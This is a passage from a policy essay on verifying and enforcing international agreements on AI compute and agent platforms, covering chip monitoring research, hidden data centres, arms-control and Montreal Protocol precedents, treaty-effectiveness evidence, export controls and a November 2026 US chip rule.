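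However, the chip would be reporting on itself while held by the government under inspection. Chip security also has a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices, which engineers can design for security and attach to existing chips. A tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips. Sensors take measurements such as electricity use, which shows roughly how much computation took place. Inspectors could then rerun random pieces of the declared work on trusted computers to check whether the results match and whether the declared jobs account for all the computation. The most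 precise version might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

Researchers made progress on all three technical layers in 2026. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their detector used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and a hardened detector still caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a similar classifier that uses readings Nvidia's chips already produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually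 Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for collecting the raw evidence inspectors would need to rule out undeclared work on a cluster.

These results are still early. At 97% accuracy, if errors were equally common for lawful and unlawful work, inspectors who took 10,000 recordings of lawful work would wrongly flag about 300. They could resolve many of these cases by measuring the same chips again, but they would need a procedure for the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation and then, if necessary, investigate more closely, demand a temporary pause or impose partial penalties.

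*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms from deployable now to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today, since the companies already collect them. But the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, including counters inside chips that measure how much computation the chips do. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and another four years to spread them widely enough. On that estimate, if work began in January 2027, most chips would have them between mid-2032 and early 2035.

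### What employees and spies can add

The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, because developing a leading model takes many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. A government that secretly broke an agreement would have to keep a similar group quiet, along with the people who build and maintain the data centres. Scher suggests paying informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission offers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

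It is unclear how well this would work against a state that chooses a small, loyal team and monitors it. AI could shrink the team further by doing more of the engineering.

Employees would also make the technical layers more reliable. A government that wanted to tamper with monitoring equipment would need engineers to do it, and any of them might report it. The layers can also make up for one another's failures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation and that they fail independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them catches it is

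1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5%

In practice the verification layers wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

A government would also choose the violation least likely to be caught. If the layers had an 87.5% chance of catching forbidden work in known data centres but only a 50% chance of finding a secret one, the government would build a secret one. Baker and colleagues therefore treat a verification system as about as strong as its weakest part.

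### Finding what a state has not declared

Scher and Thiergart plan for the hardest case, a government willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and billions more on hiding it. They want verification to make violations far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

They doubt that searching for secret buildings would achieve this. A site with 5,000 H100 chips could matter because developers are getting better at training one model across several locations. Such a site uses about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. Most data centres do no AI work, so inspectors searching for buildings would enter many places unrelated to the agreement, including sensitive government facilities.

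Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the factory, as the draft treaty would. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. At the data centres, inspectors would count random samples and use cameras to check that no chips left. This could begin within a year if governments allowed it, whereas chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But a government may be less willing to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres than to install a sensor.

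Tracking new chips doesn't find the millions already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under the agreement's control. They derive three sub-problems:

- **Preventing escape:** chips in monitored facilities must not do forbidden work.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** newly made chips must go to monitored facilities.
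- **Detecting hidden capacity:** inspectors must find existing chips that nobody declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could solve the first two with today's supply chain, at least technically. If monitoring left doubts, inspectors could cut the power to a known facility. If chip tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories involved. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse the legal and commercial obstacles to these drastic steps, or explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

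The hardest part of checking compliance is finding hidden computing capacity. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched 15% of the total to particular facilities, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the remaining chips but leave around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for about 62,500 clusters of 16 H100-class chips, the largest size the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

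Large hidden sites are easier for inspectors to find than small ones. A facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible from space. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100, nothing outside the building reveals the facility.

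These figures apply only if nobody is trying to conceal the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

### The enforcement breaking point

A method of checking compliance that works today may fail later, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of computing at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". For satellite searches, it is roughly 10,000 H100s.

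The following example is illustrative. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10,000 chips to develop today, and the computing it needs falls by the same factor every year. If the work takes equally long each time and the chips don't improve, then

chips needed after t years = 10,000 ÷ (yearly factor)ᵗ

| Years from now | Need falls threefold a year | Need falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
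| 2 | 1,111 | 278 |
| 4 | 123 | 8 |

The draft treaty's concern about research is based on the threefold rate. The sixfold rate is twice as fast and illustrates what could happen if AI systems sped up AI research, which Scher and Thiergart consider possible. Better chips would reduce the numbers further.

At the threefold rate, satellites would probably miss the project within two years. The project would need only 16 chips, the draft treaty's limit, after about 5.9 years at the threefold rate or 3.6 years at the sixfold rate. After four years at the sixfold rate, it would need only eight chips, and the draft wouldn't require the owner to register them. Ansari estimates that counters inside chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread.

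Governments that wanted such an agreement would therefore have good reason to start registering chips early. Once inspectors know where a chip is, they can keep monitoring it even if a forbidden project later needs fewer chips. If they haven't found a chip by the time a few hundred are enough for such a project, they probably never will.

Even so, Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given ability out of reach forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments understand new abilities and can prepare defences before those abilities spread. A government could also start with a higher limit, which is easier to check because only very large projects exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the threefold annual rate, that thousandfold difference equals a little over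 six years of progress.

### Why a running agent is harder to detect

So far, most of this concerns training, but an agreement on agent platforms would have to control how people use finished models. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for months, but running a copy takes far fewer. Inspectors who miss a training run may later have to look for thousands of copies.

Inspectors also cannot see an agent's purpose from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector can distinguish training from inference, but an agent that books flights and one that breaks into a port's scheduling system are both doing inference. Scher and Thiergart note that, to such sensors, a model answering questions about sport looks much the same as one answering questions about cybersecurity. In the Ningbo example, while the port's cranes were stopped, an inspector at the American data centre would have seen an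 ordinary commercial model running on ordinary chips.

An inspector looking for a forbidden agent would have to read its instructions or see its actions. Automatic filters could do some of this and pass only suspicious cases to the inspector. Scher and Thiergart think such filters might take one or two years to develop, and that it would be difficult to prove to another government that the filters are running.

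Inspectors could check which model is running more easily than what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which inspectors briefly get access to a data centre's code and record the pattern of power use and data traffic that each permitted job produces. After that, the inspectors would look only for activity that doesn't match. Scher and Thiergart rate this method as highly feasible within two years, although nobody knows how distinctive the patterns would be. The method would suit a ban on running a named model in commercial data centres much better than a ban on harmful agents, but banning the model would also stop its harmless uses.

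Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to monitor all uses of a model is to keep its weights in a few closely guarded data centres. They estimate that this would take one to five years, partly because the guards would have to stop insiders as well as foreign spies. This method can't work for an open-weight model.

Baker and colleagues think the chip features and the network taps might eventually verify even small deployments of leading models, because they record what the chips compute. The other layers probably couldn't, because running a few copies of a model takes few people and the extra electricity would be smaller than the sensors' margin of error.

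### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. Both require states to declare what they have and let international inspectors check. Inspectors under both treaties have been much better at confirming declarations than at finding what states left out.

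Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras to make sure none goes missing. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities.

Iraq, a member of the treaty, hid a uranium enrichment programme from these inspections. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear complex at Tuwaitha to check the declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered the programme. Part of it had been at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had never had reason to enter.

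In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol to close this gap. States that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes with a day's notice or less, and take samples from surfaces, where tiny particles can reveal work that a government has denied. In 1992, samples from North Korea had already suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Baker and colleagues add that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

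The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further. Members had to declare their weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy both under inspection. They declared 97 factories, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most, according to Scher and colleagues. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets, and AI companies would demand similar protection.

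Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors kept finding gaps in its declarations, and international investigators blamed its government for an attack with the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Under the convention, any member that suspects a violation can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host can't refuse. But Scher notes that no government has ever used this right.

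The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It took effect in 1975, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size from a scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

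Members then spent six years negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats but would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. The objection had some merit, because the same laboratory equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small sample can be grown into a large supply.

### What would carry over to software

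Chips resemble nuclear material in some ways that are useful for verification. Few companies can make them, they are expensive, and running large numbers of them takes buildings and power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews an argument that AI verification could become as manageable as nuclear verification if it concentrated on chips. An agent's software is more like a germ culture, because anyone who has a copy can make more.

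| What inspectors rely on | AI chips | Agent software and open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, for the most advanced chips | No, anyone can make a copy |
| Physical traces | Heat and power at large sites | Almost none |
| Proof of destruction | Inspectors can watch | Another copy may always exist |
| Many people who know | Usually, in a large project | Sometimes only the user |
| A stable danger threshold | No, fewer chips are enough each year | No, and small models keep improving |

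Nuclear inspectors benefit from a stable threshold. They use 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and that amount doesn't shrink as software improves, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI capability can fall quickly. Their detectors can also pick up radiation from a hidden container. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen AI chips to be hard to find because from a distance they look like any other computer equipment.

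Arms inspectors have also relied on measurable differences between what a treaty allows and what it forbids. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one. The banned SS-20 carried three warheads and the permitted SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart with a radiation detector. But a permitted agent and a forbidden one may run the same model and software on the same chips, and differ only in a sentence the user typed.

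The methods that depend on people carry over best. Scher points out that the chemical convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff, and that nuclear inspectors systematically read the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work. Arms treaties from the 1970s onwards also let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, and prohibited interference with that equipment. Governments could include all of these measures in an agreement on large data centres without waiting for new chips.

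An agreement that banned dangerous agents everywhere would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. It could make the ban a shared norm and give governments a reason to prosecute people they happened to catch. But the United States had given up its biological weapons before the convention took effect, while the Soviet Union expanded its programme in secret. A government would take a similar risk if it trusted a promise it couldn't check and stopped using capable agents to defend its networks.

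## Would rival states join and stay in?

Even if inspectors could check every promise, a government would sign an agreement on agents only if it expected to be better off inside than outside. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and its members have mostly kept their promises. But members could restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and their manufacturers had substitutes to sell. An agreement on agent platforms would have trouble reproducing either condition. If a rival won't sign, governments can still block sales of the technology it needs, though this has worked better for machines and chips than for software.

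### Two states and one choice

In this example with invented numbers, two states each decide whether to restrict AI agents. A state that leaves its agents unrestricted gains 4 from the business they bring. But those agents also break into computers in both countries, and each state loses 3 as a result.

| | B restricts | B doesn't restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +1 |
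| A doesn't restrict | A: +1, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If only one state leaves its agents unrestricted, that state gets 4 − 3 = 1. If neither state restricts its agents, each gains 4 but loses 3 from each of the two sets of agents, for a total of 4 − 3 − 3 = −2.

If A expects B to restrict, A gets 0 by restricting and 1 by not restricting. If A expects B not to restrict, it gets −3 by restricting and −2 by not restricting. Either way A does better by not restricting, and the same is true of B. So neither restricts and each gets −2, although each would get 0 if both restricted. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and a signed promise doesn't solve it, because each state still gains 1 by breaking its word.

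Now suppose that a state that restricts agents also imposes a trade penalty of 2 on a state that doesn't. If A restricts and B doesn't, B gets 1 − 2 = −1. B would rather restrict and get 0, so joint restriction is now stable. The bad outcome, in which neither state restricts, is also stable, because neither imposes a penalty and a state that restricted alone would go from −2 to −3.

Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will restrict with probability p, A can expect:

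- by restricting: −3 × (1 − p)
- by not restricting: −1 × p − 2 × (1 − p)

Restricting is better if p is above 1/2. With a penalty of 4, A would need to be only 25% sure that B will restrict. But penalties usually also hurt the state that imposes them. If imposing the penalty of 2 lowers A's own payoff by 1, A needs to be about 67% sure.

Whether a state stays in depends on how likely its cheating is to be detected. If B expects A to keep restricting, B gets 1 by cheating unnoticed and −1 if A catches it and imposes the penalty. Cheating therefore loses B something on average only if A catches it more than half the time. A good verification system might catch cheating that often in large data centres, but it almost certainly wouldn't for an agent on a desktop computer.

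A state doesn't need a treaty to have reason to restrict agents if they do more harm at home than they bring in gains. If unrestricted agents do 5 units of harm to their host instead of 3, and the gain is 4, the host loses 1 by leaving them alone, whatever the other state does. China's ban on OpenClaw in state offices is probably an example, since Beijing acted without waiting for other states.

An agreement is therefore most useful when the host profits and foreigners bear much of the damage. Nobody has measured the gains and losses from agents well enough to say how common this is. Governments also value these gains and losses differently. A president who thinks his country is winning a race will put the gain from unrestricted agents well above 4.

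### Why countries kept the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to end it almost entirely by 2010. According to *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, the protocol prevented large ozone losses across much of the world, and the ozone layer shows signs of recovery.

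The United States had a reason to act alone. It banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and government estimates in the 1980s suggested that the benefit of preventing skin cancer would outweigh the cost of further cuts even if no other country followed.

Other countries needed more persuasion, which the protocol provided through trade restrictions. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could lose both its suppliers and its export customers, and it lost more with every new member. The protocol also eased the fear of moving first, because it could take effect only after at least 11 states, which together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

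Poorer countries got ten more years to comply with the Montreal Protocol, and in 1990 richer members agreed to set up a fund for the poorer countries' extra costs. China joined the following year and India the year after. Governments later used the same kind of schedule for HCFCs, the less harmful gases that replaced many CFCs. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* gives 2020 as the deadline for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones.

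Substitutes made the ban less of a sacrifice. DuPont, an American company and the largest producer, could sell new chemicals to the same customers, and a ban on the old ones guaranteed a market for the replacements. Families buying refrigerators didn't care which gas they contained.

### The factories in eastern China

The protocol's most serious known violation began in about 2013, when emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, unexpectedly started to rise. Scientists reported the rise in 2018. That year the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, went to China and found widespread illegal use among foam manufacturers. In 2019 a second study traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Hebei and Shandong (EIA, *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*).

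In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) estimated emissions without needing China's permission. They combined air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with a model of how winds carry gases to estimate the emissions upwind.

| Period | CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | About 7,200 |
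| 2014–2017 | About 15,000 |
| 2019 | About 5,000 |

Some CFC-11 emissions are legal, because old foam and equipment leak the gas for decades. But emissions of two related chemicals rose and then fell before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that factories had been making new CFC-11 and stopped in 2017–2018. Park and colleagues think that the decline may be due to timely reporting and to action by the Chinese government and industry, and that the world avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. According to The Conversation (2019), Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants over the previous several years.

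China ended most of this production without any trade penalty. Publicity seems to have been enough, perhaps because the government had little reason to defend small foam makers who were breaking its own law. It might have resisted harder if its most valued industry had depended on the gas.

The episode also shows how much a good monitoring system can miss. The first public report came about five years after the first rise. Eastern China accounts for only around 60% of the global increase, and nobody has fully traced the rest. The illegal foam may still hold up to 112,000 tonnes of extra gas that will leak out over decades. Protocol members responded by starting to expand air measurements in important regions, according to the University of Bristol.

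Some production may still be evading the rules. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* analysed about 12,000 air samples and estimated that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical. Some of these emissions may be legal, because factories may use the chemical as a raw material. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* points to a similar problem with CFCs that chemical plants produce while making other products.

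### What agent platforms lack

The first condition that restrictions on agents lack is a physical trace that other countries can detect. Instruments in South Korea can detect gas from a factory in Shandong, but not an agent running in Shanghai.

Agents also have no perfect substitute. A customer who wants a trip booked without approving every step wants the same autonomy that worries a regulator. A platform could offer an agent with narrower permissions, which might be enough for most flights and hotels. But a company that uses agents to run its warehouses overnight would lose much of what it pays for, and platforms abroad could then win its business by offering unrestricted agents.

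A trade penalty would also be harder to apply. Customs officers can stop a container of refrigerators, while a subscription to an agent platform crosses the border as data. Governments could instead deny a non-member chips or cloud services, or block its platforms' payments. These penalties would hurt the non-member, but some would also hurt the punishing countries' own companies, so their governments would need more confidence in each other before acting.

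Ozone depletion harms every country, but a government may suffer little from an agent that attacks its rivals' networks, and may even want one. This may be the biggest difference between the two problems. Money could persuade a poorer country to close a badly run platform, but it is hard to imagine a fund large enough to buy out the American or Chinese AI industry.

### How often treaties work

People choose the Montreal Protocol to show that a treaty can work, so it is weak evidence about the average treaty. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every study that had tried to quantify a treaty's effect. The lead author, Steven Hoffman, writes for Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years and involved searching 11 databases and 24,096 records. The team found 224 qualifying studies, each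 about a treaty among more than two countries.

The studies measured very different outcomes, such as trade, child labour and pollution. To compare them, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a z-statistic:

z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. A z of about 2 means that chance alone would seldom produce such a result. The researchers then pooled the results in a meta-analysis and used meta-regression, a related method, to test which features of a treaty were associated with better outcomes. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants* set out their plan in advance, including comparisons by policy field and by type of enforcement. This makes it less likely that they picked out striking comparisons afterwards.

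*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results in the review, including more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments improved their reputations by signing and faced few consequences for breaking it.

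In the review, the only design choice that seemed to improve results outside trade and finance was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This fits the two-state example, in which a penalty reduces what a state gains by cheating, while a report on its conduct has no effect unless somebody acts on it. The CFC-11 case is an exception, since China acted after the reports came out.

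Poirier and Hoffman also found smaller effects when more countries took part in the negotiations, possibly because each additional country weakens the text a little. They found larger effects when studies measured them from a treaty's signing than from its entry into force. For a treaty on agents, the first result favours starting with a few governments, and the second suggests that negotiating may change behaviour before any government ratifies the treaty.

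But the evidence has serious limits. According to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, only about 82 of the 224 studies gave enough detail for the meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties. The world has more than 250,000. A z-statistic shows how clear an effect is but not how big. A study that finds a 10% fall in pollution with a standard error of 5 percentage points has a z of 2, and so does one that finds a 2% fall with a standard error of 1 percentage point.

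Countries also choose which treaties to join. If a government signs a human rights treaty because its record is getting worse and critics are pressing it, a study can mistake the deterioration for the treaty's effect. Security treaties may succeed by preventing wars, and wars that never happened are very hard to count. A study that finds no effect therefore doesn't prove that a treaty achieved nothing, and an average across environmental treaties can hide one that worked as well as the Montreal Protocol. Poirier and Hoffman call for better evidence. Their finding on enforcement is a good reason to include penalties in an agreement on agents, but it can't show that the penalties would work.

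### What the great powers refused in Geneva

Penalties don't bind a state that refuses to join. The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons are the best current test of whether the great powers will accept limits on AI that acts by itself. These weapons can find and attack targets with little or no human supervision. Governments were negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a text.

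On September 4, the last day of a round of expert talks on autonomous weapons, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that diplomats doubted any agreement was possible. According to a later Washington Post report, summarised by the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, American and Russian diplomats rewrote the draft that day. They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The Post also reported that each country had sent about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations had, and that small delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

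The United States and Russia were resisting the draft even though it was not legally binding. They may have feared that it would become the basis for a treaty. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains several provisions like those the diplomats removed, but Trump ordered an update to it in June. A government can change its own directive at any time without giving rivals the grounds to complain that a treaty would.

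One argument for the American and Russian position is military. Alexander Tyulkanov, who sits on the AI commission of France's standards association, told Kommersant that some systems, such as air defences, work better when AI has more freedom, because involving a person slows the response. He said offensive systems were different.

At a full conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 states wanted such rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the meeting agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Activists blamed mainly Russia for the outcome, but also the United States.

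Supporters could negotiate without the countries that object. Governments banned landmines this way in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial limits. More than 160 states joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it because they feared a Russian attack. As in the two-state example, they had accepted a restriction that their rival had not.

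The great powers would give up less under an agreement on commercial agent platforms than under one on weapons. They might accept it if it exempted their armed forces and intelligence services, but probably not otherwise. The exemption would leave each government free to use the agents its rivals fear most, although the agreement could still help with the freight broker and the port.

### Refusing to sell

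Suppliers don't need a rival's consent to stop selling to it. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members, eventually 17, had no treaty. They agreed on lists of goods to control, and each applied the lists through its own law. Exceptions needed every member's approval.

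Each member of a supplier club has an incentive to break the club's restrictions, because the seller keeps the profit while all the members share the danger. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape propellers to make submarines quieter and harder to find. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. The first four machines earned about $17 million, while American estimates of the cost of regaining the lost advantage ran into billions. It is uncertain how much the machines helped, since Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter.

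Toshiba Machine had described the equipment to Japanese officials as a simpler model that it was free to export. In December 1985, an employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to COCOM about it. Japan's trade ministry asked Toshiba Machine about the claim, and accepted the company's denial. The government acted only in 1987, under American pressure.

Toshiba's chairman and president then resigned, a Japanese court convicted two Toshiba Machine executives, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. Norwegian police found that companies in other member countries, including France, had made similar sales. Companies in member countries did break the rules, but the United States was a powerful member willing to punish violations, and the violators wanted access to its market.

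COCOM closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. It is looser than COCOM, whose members could veto one another's exports. Wassenaar members agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. Since 2022, Russia has held up many additions to the lists, and some members have adopted matching controls outside the group.

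### Wassenaar and hacking software

Wassenaar's nearest precedent for controlling agents dates from December 2013. European companies had been selling surveillance software to repressive governments, which used it to break into dissidents' phones and computers. Members therefore agreed to control the trade in tools for "intrusion software", which gets past a device's protections to take data or change how the device works. They listed the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, since that would have made every infected phone an illegal export.

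When the United States published a draft rule in 2015, security researchers objected that the definition covered their own work. Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a German company's phone. To prove the flaw is real, she sends code that exploits it to the company and explains how the code works. Under a broad reading, she might need an export licence before warning the company, and criminals could use the flaw while she waited. The draft drew more than 250 comments, almost all critical, and the US government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

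In December 2017 members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the wording on software that operates intrusion tools. The United States applied the controls in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The EU had applied them since the end of 2014. In 2016 Italy used them to withdraw the general export licence of Hacking Team, one of the best-known surveillance companies, which then needed permission for individual sales outside Europe.

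A supplier club for agents would find it harder to define its target. Wassenaar covers software "specially designed" for intrusion tools, and an agent platform that books flights has another purpose even if it can also break into a port. A definition based on what the platform can do would cover a vast number of ordinary products. Wassenaar's lists also exempt software that anyone can freely obtain, so they would not cover OpenClaw. Members could remove the exemption, but they would still have no practical way to stop downloads.

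The 2013 controls did work on a company that had a known location, a product to sell and a government willing to refuse it a licence. Similar controls might be enough for a group of states that wanted to stop companies from selling specialised hacking agents to foreign police forces. The 2017 exemptions would also be a sensible starting point for protecting defenders who use agents to find security flaws.

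### The American chip rule of November 2026

A group of supplier countries can restrict chips more easily than software. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States has limited sales of AI chips to China since 2022. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on chipmaking machines in 2023, after American pressure.

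Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to stop them from doing so on a large scale. Its announcement, BIS (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It took effect three days later and has these main parts, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

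- **Data centres anywhere.** A company needs a licence to supply advanced American AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- **Five more countries.** Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.
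- **Chip factories.** Manufacturers have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for a foreign designer needs no licence.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence too, unless they involve only approved companies.

The computing limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. It applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary exceeds the limit, which applies because the parent is Chinese. If the data centre began this business before the rule came out, it has until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. If it starts now with chips it already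 owns, it needs permission first. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers changes in how a data centre uses its chips. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

The Commerce Department also says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, and may put offenders on an export blacklist. This resembles the penalty in the two-state example, except that the United States isn't restricting itself in return. Malaysia has already said its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. But China can't escape the penalty by restricting its own agents, so the rule is more likely to encourage it to make its own chips than to join an agreement.

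China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures unless the two governments resolved the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China can retaliate strongly because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms companies need. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire late in November. Yet Xi received Trump with unusual warmth in Shenzhen two days after the rule came out, and the two sides kept talking about AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times, thinks China wants to stop the controls from escalating and would be wise not to reimpose its own on rare earths, because that would wreck the trade truce.

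The evidence of smuggling before the rule is considerable, though much of it consists of allegations:

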